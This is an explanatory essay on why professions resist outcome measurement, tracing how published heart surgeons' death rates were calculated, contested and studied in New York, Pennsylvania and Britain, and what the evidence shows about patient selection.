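# Why professions resist outcome measurement, and what that means for judging AI in skilled work

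## What outcome measurement is and why a profession might oppose it

Outcome measurement means judging skilled workers by what happened to the people they served. The results can differ from those of the more familiar method, which is judging workers by their training. Suppose two heart surgeons hold the same license and passed the same exams. Over several years, with patients who were about equally ill, the first loses one patient in every hundred and the second loses three. The death rates give a patient a reason to prefer the first surgeon, even though both have the same credentials.

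Such gaps exist in emergency repairs of a torn aorta. *Determinants of outcomes following surgery for type A acute aortic dissection*, a study by researchers working with Britain's national audit of heart surgery, found that death rates differed between surgeons even after adjustment for each patient's predicted risk and for how many of these operations the surgeon and the hospital did in a year. By its estimate, the odds of death with a surgeon one standard deviation worse than average work out to about 1.6 times the average. In 2015, according to *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care*, five American states published risk-adjusted death rates for named heart surgeons, meaning rates corrected for how difficult the cases were.

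Surgeons, teachers and many licensed occupations have fought scores like these. Some of that opposition protected the workers, and some of it was based on valid criticisms of the scores. Telling the two apart is hard, and it matters again now that AI systems do parts of the same work and people have to decide how to judge them.

### Inputs, process and outcomes

The usual vocabulary comes from the physician Avedis Donabedian's *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (1966, reprinted 2005), which distinguishes the structure of care, its process and its outcome.

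Structure covers everything surrounding the work, including staff qualifications, equipment and how a hospital organizes its money. For professions, the most important part of structure is the input standard, a requirement about who may do the work, such as a degree, an exam or a license. Input standards are easy to check, since a person either has the license or doesn't. They are based on the assumption that good preparation leads to good work, but Donabedian warned that the link between structure and either process or outcome was often not well established.

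A process measure scores whether the worker followed the right steps, such as whether a doctor took a full history, ordered the tests that the symptoms called for, and had grounds to operate. Donabedian thought this came closer than outcomes to showing whether a doctor practices medicine properly, given current medical knowledge. But someone has to decide what the right steps are, and the assessor usually has to trust the records. Donabedian cites an investigator, Lembcke, who rechecked the work of one hospital's pathologist. The pathologist had reported an overgrown womb lining in 60 to 65 percent of the tissue scrapings, but the true figure was between 5 and 8 percent. An assessor who relied on the charts could have given full marks to doctors who responded correctly to a false finding.

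An outcome measure is a score based on what happened to the patient, pupil or client, not on the worker's training or methods. Few people dispute that survival and recovery matter, and deaths are easy to count. But a patient's result depends on how much medicine can do for the condition and many other factors, as well as on how well the doctor did. Some results take decades to appear, and a high death rate doesn't show what went wrong. Donabedian listed these limits to urge care in using outcomes, which he still called "the ultimate validators of the effectiveness and quality of medical care".

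The same division applies to other work, such as teaching. A school can check whether a teacher holds a certificate, observe a lesson, or calculate a value-added score, an estimate of how much the teacher raised pupils' test scores beyond what a statistical model predicted.

### What makes an occupation a profession

Sociologists have proposed many definitions of a profession. The most useful one here is from Freidson (1989), *Theory and the Professions*, which defines a profession as an occupation whose members control recruitment, training and the work they do. Their control is complete only if, by law or custom, no one else may supervise or evaluate the work. Freidson contrasts this with control by customers, through what they choose to buy, and control by a central authority, such as the state or a firm's managers. An outcome measure strengthens both alternatives, because a customer or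 manager can read a death rate without medical training.

Professions get this unusual position by persuading people with power to grant it. They argue that their work is important and too complex for outsiders to judge, so the public must rely on members' dedication and on their judging one another. Wolinsky (1988), in *The Professional Dominance Perspective, Revisited*, summarizes Freidson's earlier work on how formal institutions then shield the profession from "competition, intervention, evaluation, and direction by others". American medicine won its autonomy around 1910, when the Flexner report exposed a gap between medical knowledge and its application. Organized medicine received a near-monopoly in exchange for promising good care.

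Freidson thought that a profession nobody else can regulate may go lax and come to believe sincerely that it is policing itself when it isn't. He blamed this on the profession's autonomy, not on the character of the people who become doctors. There is also a serious case for self-regulation. *Competence-based education misses the essence of the medical profession* describes it as a social contract that, when doctors carry it out well, may best assure the quality of care and protect patients from too much government or commercial influence.

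Andrew Abbott argues in *Jurisdictional Conflicts* (1986) that professions compete for control of work, and that this competition drives their history. What they win is called jurisdiction, a recognized and often legally exclusive claim to a kind of task. Abbott examined complaints about unqualified legal practice in England from 1870 to 1940 and in two American states from 1910 to 1950. He found that the chief competitors of American lawyers were corporations, while the chief competitor of British lawyers was the state.

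### Four reasons to object

The least flattering reason is that measurement threatens professionals' income and independence. Published scores take away the equal footing that a license gives its holders. Members with poor scores may lose clients, and even those with good scores may have to answer to an insurer. Measurement may also show that people without a license get equally good results. Freidson put less weight on how much professionals earn than on how secure their earnings are, and that security comes from reserving the work and its supervision for people with credentials. He also noticed that lawyers for large corporations have less power over their clients than lawyers who serve individuals and small businesses. Scattered clients can't easily tell a professional what to do, but public scores give them a little of the leverage that a corporation already has.

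A profession may also object because the score is wrong. Suppose a surgeon's true death rate is 2 percent and the surgeon does 100 operations. By chance alone, the surgeon has about a 13 percent probability of no deaths and about a 14 percent probability of four or more, so two equally good surgeons can easily look very different. A score's reliability is the share of its variation that reflects real differences rather than chance, and it is lower when there are few cases. Northwell Health's publicity piece *Northwell cardiac surgery, cardiology programs rank among New York’s best* reports that only one surgeon in the state had a bypass death rate significantly below the statewide rate in 2017–2019. That could mean that New York's bypass surgeons are nearly all alike, or that three years of cases are too few to show which of them are better. The score can also be unfair to a surgeon whose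 patients are sicker in ways the risk adjustment misses, and that error won't average out with more cases.

Scores can also do damage once people work to improve them. A surgeon might turn away difficult patients because they may worsen a published score, a response known as patient selection. The standard explanation for such behavior is an economic model in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991). In the version most relevant here, a worker divides limited attention among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. Because the worker doesn't dislike all work, they will do a certain amount for a flat wage and divide it however the employer asks. But if the employer pays for performance on the measured tasks, every hour spent on anything else costs the worker money, so they shift their attention to the measured tasks.

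An invented example shows how much harm this can do. A teacher has ten hours a week for preparation and spends five on material for a standardized test and five on teaching pupils to build an argument. Suppose the value to the pupils is the product of the two, here 25, because neither is much use alone. The school then introduces a bonus that depends on test scores, and the teacher works twelve hours instead of ten, all on the test. Scores rise, but the value to the pupils falls to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove the general result for a home contractor whose unmeasured work is essential to the job. The best contract is a fixed wage with no incentive pay, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk. They use this to explain why home remodeling contracts rarely include incentives for finishing on time, although delays are common, while commercial construction contracts, where buyers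 can specify and check quality, often do.

The result depends on its assumptions. If teaching for the test makes it easier to teach students to argue, the case for the bonus gets stronger. The employer can also give the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another. And the harm comes from attaching money to the score, so the model gives no reason to object to a score that affects nobody's income. A profession that uses this argument also concedes that its members may not put clients first as firmly as it claims, because members who did so firmly enough would keep doing the uncounted work whatever the bonus.

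A profession might object even to a perfect measure that cost nobody any money, because whoever chooses the measure decides what good work is, and the profession may regard that decision as its own. Wolinsky recounts how Freidson replied to sociologists who argued that medicine was losing its autonomy because doctors increasingly worked under rules and supervision. Freidson answered that the orders still came from other doctors, so the profession as a body had lost nothing. On that view, doctors would probably put up with close scrutiny from colleagues but fight much lighter scrutiny from a state health department. Another sociologist, Marie Haug, thought that computerized algorithms for assessing symptoms were eroding medicine's monopoly on knowledge. Freidson replied that members of the profession decide what goes into the computer and know how to use what comes out, but this answer holds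 only as long as they make that decision.

Professions have a reason besides vanity to want to define good work, since choosing an outcome takes judgment. A statistician might choose badly, for example by using survival to judge treatment of a disease that cripples without killing. But professionals can also choose the wrong standard. Donabedian cites research on children born with a dislocated hip. Doctors considered it good medicine to fix the joint in one position, but this could cripple Navajo patients, who spent much of their time seated on the floor or in the saddle.

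### Telling self-protection from a valid objection

These reasons can all operate at once, and a professional association will naturally talk more about faulty scores than about income. Three questions help, and they can be put to any dispute over a measure:

1. Does the profession accept the measure when it is confidential?
2. Does it propose a better one?
3. Does it demand the same measure of its rivals?

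Keeping results confidential removes most of the financial stakes and the incentive to game the score. A profession that still refuses measurement either wants to protect its control or thinks the measure is worthless even as a private warning. If a profession accepts confidential measurement but opposes publication, its motive is harder to identify, because it would behave the same way whether it wanted to protect weak members or feared that publication would lead members to avoid high-risk patients.

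A profession that proposes an alternative measure takes a risk, because the alternative might be adopted. The proposal is therefore decent evidence of good faith, provided that it is specific and the profession would accept the results. A promise of a better measure that is always a few years off is weak evidence, as is a substitute that only members of the profession can score.

The question about rivals reveals a different kind of inconsistency. *Knowledge Claims, Jurisdictional Control and Professional Status* recounts how Dutch doctors opposed letting nurses prescribe medicines. They feared prescribing errors, and they argued that "only a doctor is capable of diagnosing". The first objection is about outcomes and the second is about who prescribes. Doctors who cared mainly about errors should welcome a count of errors by both groups, on comparable patients. A profession that finds outcome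 scores too crude for its own members but indispensable for newcomers needs to justify the difference. It may be able to, since an untried newcomer can reasonably face a heavier burden of proof than a group with a long record.

The answers are evidence of motive but don't prove it. They come from associations, whose leaders, as Freidson notes, speak for both members and nonmembers, so a statement may be self-serving when most of the profession is sincere, or sincere when most of it is self-serving. An objection can also be correct whatever its motive, since surgeons who fear for their incomes can still be right that 100 operations are too few.

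### Capture

A profession may go beyond resisting a standard and write it itself. A standard or regulator is said to be captured when it comes to serve the group it is supposed to judge. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A rule that is worth a great deal to a few producers may cost each member of the public very little, so the producers organize, supply politicians with votes and money, and usually meet no organized opposition. Producers have a harder time where their customers are organized. For example, veterinarians sell mainly to livestock farmers, and states with a lot of livestock relative to their rural population were later to license them.

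Stigler expected any occupation with enough political power to try to control entry, but his account also covers businesses. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000-pound loads if they served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroads, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one. The railroads held back a rival through what looked like a rule about trucks. A company that sells a product has the same reasons as a guild to want a say in how others test it, because its stake is large and concentrated while each patient or pupil has a small one. The three questions apply to sellers as well as professions.

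Stigler's "as a rule" was too strong. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that industries have often fought regulation and lost, and that his evidence can't rule out that occupations won licensing earliest in big cities because the public needed it most there. They add that a rule can serve an industry and the public at once. The economist Sam Peltzman, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), thinks the theory fits trucking and occupational licensing but doesn't easily explain later "social regulation", such as environmental rules. So if a profession or company gains from a standard, that is a reason to check who wrote it and what it leaves out, but the standard may still be good.

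## Surgeons' published death rates: how they are calculated, who opposed them and what they changed

Heart surgery has the longest public record of individual professionals' results, but the dispute over such records began earlier, before the First World War, with Ernest Codman, a surgeon at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. He wanted hospitals to judge surgeons by their patients' outcomes.

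### Codman's end result cards

*The End Results of Health Care* (Donabedian, 1989) describes Codman's system. The hospital kept an "end result card" for each patient, recording the symptoms, the diagnosis that guided treatment, the treatment plan, any complications, the diagnosis at discharge and the result each year until it was clear whether the treatment had worked. A committee of trustees, administrators and doctors reviewed the bad results and looked for the cause of each. Codman's list of possible causes included lack of skill, poor judgment, a wrong diagnosis, inadequate equipment and incurable disease. He never adjusted the results statistically for how ill the patients were. Donabedian suggests this may be because a committee that judges case by case doesn't need to.

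Massachusetts General promoted surgeons by seniority, which Codman thought incompatible with judging them by results. He doubted that the hospital would promote him or adopt his ideas, so in 1911 he opened a private hospital with ten or twelve beds. He resigned from Massachusetts General in 1914, just after it promoted his senior colleague. On the day he learned that it had accepted his resignation, he applied to be its surgeon-in-chief, arguing that his patients had done better over the previous ten years than those of other surgeons.

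The next year Codman chaired a meeting of the county medical society on hospital efficiency and unveiled a cartoon. It showed the residents of Boston's wealthy Back Bay as an ostrich with its head in the sand, kicking golden eggs (profitable operations) toward Harvard's doctors. The hospital's trustees and the university's president looked on, unsure whether to tell the public that the operations were inappropriate. Some of the audience walked out and others stood up to protest, though Codman thought most were amused. He lost friends, income, the society's chairmanship and his teaching post at Harvard. Few colleagues referred patients to his small hospital, which was on average no more than half full.

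It is hard to say how much of this was resistance to measurement, because Codman had also insulted his colleagues. But his plan did threaten them, since it would have moved power from the doctors to the hospital's superintendent and trustees. He also urged charitable hospitals to publish their results so that patients could choose between them, at a time when the profession disapproved of advertising. He published his own, covering all 141 deaths under his care in 15 years at Massachusetts General and all 337 cases from the first few years of his own hospital. Yet by his account Massachusetts General was still keeping end result cards after he left. The hospital apparently accepted the records as long as they stayed private and didn't determine who became chief.

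Codman's reports also listed conditions that he had decided, after studying his results, to stop treating. One was a type of broken collarbone in young women who wore low-necked gowns, because he had left one such patient with an unsightly lump. He thought that other hospitals should do the same and leave difficult cases to whoever handled them best. When measuring results leads a surgeon to refuse a patient, the patient benefits if a better surgeon takes the case but is harmed if a needed operation never happens. Much of the research on published death rates is about which of these happened.

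### How New York came to name its surgeons

In 1988 New York's health commissioner saw figures showing that death rates after heart surgery differed widely between the state's hospitals. The figures didn't show whether the cause was poor care or sicker patients. From 1989 the health department collected detailed data on every coronary artery bypass graft (CABG), an operation that uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blocked heart artery. According to Mount Sinai's *Cardiac Surgery Reporting in NY State*, the department first gave results to the New York Times in 1990 with hospitals numbered instead of named, and the names came out the next day.

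The newspaper Newsday then sued under the state's Freedom of Information Law for the results of individual surgeons, and the department fought the suit. According to *M.D.'s Describe Concerns About Public Release of Outcome Statistics* (Chassin, Hannan and DeBuono, 1996), officials objected that each surgeon did so few operations a year that the death rates would swing widely and readers would misinterpret them. The department lost in court, and Newsday published the rates in December 1991.

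The officials' worry was reasonable. *Quality Report Cards, Selection of Cardiac Surgeons, and Racial Disparities* (Mukamel, Weimer and colleagues, 2004) reports that surgeons' first risk-adjusted death rates ranged from zero to 62.26 percent, with a median of 3.51 percent. Hardly any surgeon would lose three in five bypass patients over a long run of cases, so the highest rate almost certainly came from a handful of operations.

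Doctors were furious. The Cardiac Advisory Committee, the group of surgeons, cardiologists and others that guided the program, voted overwhelmingly to recommend that hospitals hide each surgeon's identity in the data they submitted. This would have kept the names out of the newspapers, but it would also have prevented the state from learning, even privately, which surgeons had poor results. The doctors had good reason to distrust any promise of secrecy, because a court ruling had just put confidential data in the newspapers, though a profession that rejects even confidential measurement normally looks self-protective.

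The department wanted to keep the names because earlier research in New York had shown that surgeons who did more bypasses had lower death rates. In 1992 the two sides agreed to pool three years of results and name only surgeons who had done at least 200 operations in one hospital over that period. This partly answered the doctors' statistical objection and allowed publication to continue. Pennsylvania published its own rates for hospitals and surgeons in November 1992.

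Hospitals and their doctors also feared that patients would overreact, that the data on patients' risks were inaccurate and that the adjustment did too little for those who took the sickest patients. Chassin and colleagues concede that the early news stories were superficial and emphasized differences of a few tenths of a percentage point between hospitals. But they defend the program on accuracy, because auditors compared samples of the submitted data with medical records and found no statistically significant difference between the expected death rates calculated from each.

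RCFP's *Newspapers win access to physicians' names in state database* reports that a state appeals court again sided with the newspapers in a later, separate case. The court ordered the release of physicians' names and rejected the department's argument that the names could reveal who the patients were.

### The calculation

New York compares the deaths that a surgeon's patients suffered with the deaths that the same patients would have suffered if the surgeon had performed exactly as well as the state as a whole. New York State Department of Health's *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018) describes the steps. Hospitals report about 40 characteristics of each patient, such as age and whether the kidneys have failed. The department's statisticians then use the whole state's results to estimate how much each characteristic raises or lowers the odds of death. They do this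 with a logistic regression, which has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is a patient's probability of dying, each x is a characteristic of the patient, and each b is the weight that the model gives to that characteristic. Adding up the probabilities for all of a surgeon's patients gives the expected number of deaths. Suppose that three patients have probabilities of 0.5, 1.5 and 7 percent. The expected number of deaths among them is 0.09, and the expected death rate is 0.09 / 3, or 3 percent. The published score is then

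risk-adjusted rate = (observed deaths / expected deaths) × statewide rate

For example, a surgeon might lose 6 patients in 150 operations, an observed death rate of 4 percent. If the patients were sicker than average, the model might predict 4.5 deaths, or 3 percent. With a statewide rate of 2 percent, the surgeon's risk-adjusted rate would be (6 / 4.5) × 2, or 2.67 percent. The surgeon lost a third more patients than expected, although the observed rate was twice the statewide rate.

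The adjustment can greatly change how hospitals compare. In 2015, 3.09 percent of bypass patients died at Lenox Hill Hospital and 2.11 percent died at Buffalo General. Lenox Hill's patients were sicker, with an expected death rate of 1.84 percent, compared with 1.25 percent at Buffalo General. After adjustment, the two hospitals' death rates were almost identical, at 2.61 and 2.62 percent.

The model can use only what hospitals record, which gives them a reason to record more risk factors. If a hospital starts noting every sign of lung disease, its expected deaths rise and its score improves, although no patient does better. Reported risk factors rose sharply after the New York program began, and Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld argued in 1995 that this explained a substantial part of the state's apparent improvement. Audits can catch an invented diagnosis more easily than they can correct a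 trend caused by hospitals recording conditions they used to leave out.

### How much is chance

New York's minimum of 200 operations reduces the role of chance but doesn't remove it. Among 100 surgeons whose true death rate is 2 percent, about 14 would show a rate of 4 percent or more after 100 operations each, and about five would after 200.

To allow for this, the state prints a 95 percent confidence interval around each rate, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result. It flags a hospital or surgeon only when the whole range lies above or below the statewide rate. In 2015 that rate was 1.56 percent, and the state flagged just one of 38 hospitals, University Hospital in Brooklyn, which had lost 6 of 36 patients. Its adjusted rate was 12.60 percent, with an interval from 4.60 to 27.43. Buffalo General had 10 deaths where the model expected about 6, which was not enough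 for a flag. At University Hospital Upstate, a single death in 31 operations produced an adjusted rate of 4.75 percent, three times the state's, but the interval ran from 0.06 to 26.44, so readers can conclude almost nothing about the hospital from that rate.

The strict threshold that protects average surgeons from being flagged by chance also misses some poor ones. If a surgeon has 200 patients of average risk over three years, in a state where the death rate is 2 percent, the expected number of deaths is 4, and a flag at the 95 percent level would require about 9. A surgeon whose true death rate is 4 percent, double the state's, has only about a 41 percent chance of reaching 9, so three years of data would miss that surgeon more often than not. Surgeons who complain that the scores are noisy are right, but the noise hides some bad surgeons as well as harming some good ones.

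### Why a surgeon might turn patients away

The objection with the most serious consequences was that surgeons might turn away sicker patients. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002) explain in *Is More Information Better* that surgeons might do this because they know more about a patient than the state's database records. The database may list two patients as diabetics, but the surgeon can see that one has a far worse case, and turning that patient away improves the surgeon's score.

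Better risk adjustment wouldn't entirely remove the temptation to turn away sick patients. Suppose the average surgeon loses 1 percent of healthy patients and 10 percent of sick ones, while a weak surgeon loses 1 percent and 20 percent. The model identifies every sick patient correctly, and the statewide rate is 2 percent. If 20 of the weak surgeon's 100 patients are sick, the model predicts 2.8 deaths but 4.8 occur on average, so the adjusted rate is 3.4 percent. If the surgeon accepts only 5 sick patients, the rate drops to 2.7 percent. If the surgeon accepts none, it drops to 2 percent, the statewide average, though the surgeon has not improved. Codman would have approved of the surgeon turning sick patients away, as long as those patients went to someone better.

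A cautious surgeon may also avoid very sick patients for fear of bad luck, even when the risk adjustment is right on average. Outcomes for these patients are less predictable, and a few unlucky deaths can put a surgeon at the bottom of a published list and ruin a reputation, while a lucky run brings a smaller gain.

In a 1996 survey in Pennsylvania by Eric Schneider and Arnold Epstein, cited by Dranove and colleagues, 63 percent of heart surgeons said the reports had made them less willing to operate on the sickest patients, and 59 percent of cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, said such patients had become harder to place. Surgeons who opposed the reports had an incentive to exaggerate the harm, but doing so meant admitting that they refused people who might need surgery. The cardiologists had less at stake and reported much the same problem. But a survey of doctors can't show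 how many patients went without an operation, or what happened to them.

### Did fewer patients die?

In New York, the risk-adjusted death rate after bypass surgery fell 41 percent from 1989 through 1992, according to work by Hannan, Kumar and colleagues. *The Decline in Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Surgery Mortality*, a related paper by the same group, covered all 57,187 patients who had a bypass and no other major heart surgery in the state over those years. In Pennsylvania, the death rate fell 26 percent over the first four years of the state's consumer guide to bypass surgery, according to *Make cardio stats work for, not against you* (1997).

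Edward Hannan and Mark Chassin, who both worked on the New York program, helped write these early studies. That is no reason to reject their figures, but a fall in death rates after publication doesn't show that publication caused it. *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery*, by Ghali, Ash and colleagues, looked at Massachusetts, which had no statewide reporting at the time. Its death rate for bypass patients fell from 4.7 percent in 1990 to 3.3 percent in 1994. After risk adjustment the fall was 42 percent, about as large as New York's. Surgery was improving in many places, and the progress credited to New York's reports may have happened without them.

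New York looks better when compared with the whole country. Among patients in Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, deaths after bypass surgery fell by 33 percent in New York and 19 percent nationwide, according to a study summarized in California Healthline's *A Review Of New York's Bypass Scorecards*. The study also found that the share of New York residents who had their bypass out of state fell from 12.5 to 11.3 percent. *Publishing CABG results may mean better outcomes* reports a common charge by critics, that New York's surgeons were protecting their records by sending high-risk patients elsewhere. The fall makes it unlikely that large numbers of patients were sent away, but it doesn't rule out a change in which patients left.

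New Jersey is a useful comparison because its program started later. Hannan's *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery* followed Medicare patients from 1994 to 1999 in regions with public reports or organized improvement programs. New Jersey was the only region to start its program during those years, and the only one with a significant fall in its risk-adjusted death rate. The study grouped public reports with regional improvement programs, some of which kept surgeons' results confidential, so it can't show that publication itself lowered death rates.

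The most convincing evidence of improvement comes from individual hospitals. *Managed competition*, an article in a trade newsletter, describes one that lost 11 of 42 emergency bypass patients in 1992. Staff found that they were spending too little time stabilizing patients before surgery and were using balloon pumps, which help a failing heart circulate blood, less often than other hospitals did. They changed both practices, and in 1993 the hospital operated on more emergency patients, 54, and all survived. Chance can't plausibly explain a change that large. Chassin credited the help the hospital had in analyzing its results, and said that reporting them alone wouldn't have been enough.

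### Counting the patients who never had the operation

The studies that compared death rates among bypass patients all have a weakness. If surgeons stop operating on the sickest people, the death rate among those who have surgery falls, even if more people with heart disease die. Surgeons can't choose who has a heart attack, so Dranove and colleagues also followed everyone over 65 on Medicare who entered a hospital with one between 1987 and 1994. The researchers compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes trends shared by all the states, such as patients getting healthier or surgeons improving.

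They measured how ill patients were by how much Medicare had spent on their hospital care in the year before treatment:

| Average hospital spending in the year before treatment | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
| Bypass patients, Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey | $5,015 | $4,934 | −1.6% |
| Bypass patients, all other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |
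| Heart attack patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
| Heart attack patients, all other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |

The health of heart attack patients changed in much the same way everywhere. But bypass patients became noticeably healthier in the two states with published rates, and hardly changed elsewhere. In the full analysis, which accounted for differences between hospitals, the decline in bypass patients' illness was between 2.4 and 5.3 percent.

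The shift happened mostly because surgeons operated on more of the healthier patients. A heart attack patient's probability of having a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of about 13 percent, and the whole increase came from patients who hadn't been in the hospital the year before. The rate of angioplasty, in which a cardiologist opens a blocked artery with a balloon instead of surgery, fell by 1.2 to 1.7 points. Patients also waited longer for treatment.

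Some of what Codman had hoped for happened too. Heart attack patients within each hospital became more alike in how ill they were, and the sicker ones increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which the researchers used as a rough stand-in for good ones. But on balance patients were worse off. Among heart attack patients who had been in the hospital the previous year, the rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points from 9.4 percent, and the rate of further heart attacks by about 0.5 points from 5.5 percent. The death rate among these patients rose by 0.82 points under one assumption about when the reports took effect, but under the other the rise was too small to distinguish from chance. Healthier patients gained nothing measurable from their extra operations, and Medicare's hospital spending went up.

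The strongest part of the paper is a check that the researchers ran on their own data. When they looked only at bypass patients, as earlier studies had, they also found that deaths within a year fell, by about one percentage point. This was close to the fall of 0.7 points that an earlier study had found for New York. The optimistic and pessimistic studies therefore differ mainly in which patients they count. To judge whether publication was good for people with heart disease, a study has to include those who were refused surgery.

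The pessimistic result has its own weaknesses. Only New York and Pennsylvania had published these rates, so anything else that changed there during those years could distort the comparison. Spending in the previous year is also a crude measure of illness, since about 70 percent of heart attack patients had none. When the researchers allowed for the two states already being on a different trend before the reports, that trend accounted for the changes in treatment, but the worse outcomes remained. This weakens the explanation that the changes in treatment led to the worse outcomes. In a comparison with only the three neighboring states, the rise in spending was no longer statistically significant, but sicker patients still fared worse and their bypass rate fell by almost one percentage point.

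The researchers also had at most four years of data after publication. They warned that benefits might come later, as weak surgeons gave up the operation and others improved. The first of these seems to have happened. Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein reported in 2006 that New York surgeons with the highest death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice in the state after each report came out. Massachusetts, once the example of a state without reports, began to require them in 2002. According to DAIC's *Mandatory Public Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting Reporting Associated With Better Patient Outcomes* (2018), results there over the following 13 years were better than the national ones. That study covered a much longer period than Dranove and colleagues did, but it followed only patients who had surgery, so it can't show what happened to those who didn't have it.

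### Patients in shock

The clearest case that doctors select patients to protect their published death rates concerns people in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts pump so weakly that their blood pressure has collapsed. Many die whatever doctors do, but an emergency procedure may be their best chance. New York has collected angioplasty results since 1991 and publishes those too, so a cardiologist who tries to save such a patient may end up with a worse death rate.

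In a 2005 study, Mauro Moscucci and colleagues compared angioplasty patients in New York with those in Michigan, which didn't publish results. Patients in shock made up 0.38 percent of the New York group and 2.56 percent of the Michigan group. New York's lower death rate disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were. Karen Joynt and colleagues later studied Medicare heart attack patients nationally, whether or not they had angioplasty. In 2010, about 42 percent of those in shock or cardiac arrest had angioplasty in states that published results, against about 47 percent elsewhere. Among all the heart attack patients, though, the death rate was about the same in both groups of states. Either some of the angioplasties not done would have had no benefit, or the harm to some patients was too small to show up in the overall death rate.

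Since 2006, on the advice of its Cardiac Advisory Committee, New York's health department has left patients in shock out of its published reports, so that doctors can accept these patients without fear for their scores. One reason the department gave was that its data couldn't always show how great the risk was for these patients. In 2013–2015 the change removed 610 of 60,820 heart operations, or 1 percent. The profession's objection was specific and came with a remedy that left the rest of the measure in place. Later research found that angioplasty for patients in shock became more common in New York after the change, which suggests that the reports had discouraged doctors from treating them.

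With this remedy, outsiders can no longer see from the reports how well hospitals treat some of the patients most likely to die. Dranove and colleagues propose instead publishing results for everyone with an illness, such as a heart attack, rather than everyone who has a given procedure. A patient's outcome would then count in the hospital's results even if the hospital refused to operate. But because many people treat each heart attack patient, this measures hospitals better than surgeons, and it would draw attention away from the individual surgeons whom Newsday wanted to name.

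### Whether patients or surgeons respond

Chassin and colleagues found little sign that published death rates led New York's bypass patients to choose better hospitals, although the usual argument for publication is that patients will choose better surgeons and the others will have to improve. Hospitals with significantly high death rates treated 8.7 percent of the state's bypass patients in 1989 and 9.5 percent in 1993. Schneider and Epstein later surveyed bypass patients in Pennsylvania and found that only about one in eight had known of the state's guide before surgery.

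Mukamel and colleagues found more movement between surgeons. They studied 13,078 older New Yorkers who had bypasses in 1991 and 1992, and split each surgeon's death rate into two parts: what a patient or referring doctor could have guessed from visible facts, such as the surgeon's hospital and years of experience, and what only the report could reveal. Before publication, the hidden part made almost no difference to whom patients chose. Afterward, each additional percentage point of it cut the odds that a patient would choose the surgeon by about 6 percent. If one patient in ten would otherwise have picked a surgeon, a death rate five points higher than the visible facts suggested would reduce that share to about 7.5 percent. Black patients were as responsive as white patients. Higher prices put patients off only after the reports came out, perhaps because patients had previously taken price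 as a sign of quality.

The study has no comparison state, and Medicare began to change how it paid surgeons in 1992, which makes the result for price harder to interpret. The effect on choice is also modest. Jha and Epstein, who looked at a longer period in New York, found that how well surgeons and hospitals did in the reports was not associated with later changes in their share of patients.

So improvement may have come mainly from the surgeons. The economist Jonathan Kolstad (2013) tested this in Pennsylvania by separating two things surgeons could learn from a report. One was how patients were likely to react, which affects surgeons' income. The other was how they compared with colleagues, counting only what was new to them and had no bearing on demand. Surgeons responded about four times as strongly to the second. This is to the profession's credit, since it suggests that many surgeons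 wanted to do well and improved when they learned that they weren't. It also weakens the case for publishing names, because registries run by surgeons could give them the same information confidentially. But colleagues could read the Pennsylvania reports too, and it is difficult to separate a wish to operate well from a wish not to look bad in front of other surgeons.

### Britain after Bristol

Britain began publishing surgeons' death rates after a scandal. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, babies who had heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary died far more often than those treated elsewhere in England. Stephen Bolsin, an anesthetist there, collected figures and reported his concerns, with little effect for years. A public inquiry under Ian Kennedy reported in 2001 that between 1991 and 1995 about 30 to 35 more children under the age of one had died at Bristol than would have died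 in a typical English unit. It also found confusion over who was responsible for monitoring the quality of care. Codman had made the same complaint in Boston, where the public assumed that somebody was checking the results but nobody was.

The inquiry wanted patients to be able to see how hospitals and their specialist teams performed. OHE's *To Publish Or Not* (2004) set out the arguments for and against publishing hospital outcomes. Publication might promote public trust, support patients' choices and push hospitals to act, but routine data had limitations, readers could misinterpret the figures, and publication could have harmful side effects. As had happened in New York, a newspaper then obtained and published heart surgeons' death rates. The Guardian did this in 2005, using Britain's new Freedom of Information Act. The heart surgeons' professional society joined the health care regulator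 in publishing results from 2006. In 2013 the National Health Service in England extended publication to individual specialists in about ten fields, and a handful of surgeons refused to take part.

British researchers have looked for evidence that surgeons avoid high-risk patients and mostly haven't found it. Ben Bridgewater and colleagues studied 25,730 patients who had bypass surgery under 30 surgeons in northwest England between 1997 and 2005. The observed death rate fell from 2.4 to 1.8 percent, while the rate predicted from patients' condition rose from 3.0 to 3.5 percent, and surgeons did not operate on fewer high-risk patients. These results are reassuring, but the study included only people who had surgery, not those who were turned away, and the rise in predicted deaths could partly reflect more thorough recording of patients' risks, as in New York.

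A 2018 study of bowel cancer surgery by Abigail Vallance and colleagues avoided the first of these problems by starting with everyone in England diagnosed with the disease. If surgeons had become more selective after 2013, a smaller share of patients would have had the cancer removed. The share stayed at about 63 percent. Patients who had planned operations were about as high-risk as before, but their death rate within 90 days fell from 2.8 to 2.1 percent. The study had no comparison group without publication, so it can't show that the reports caused the fall, but it is good evidence that bowel cancer surgeons did not avoid high-risk patients on a large scale.

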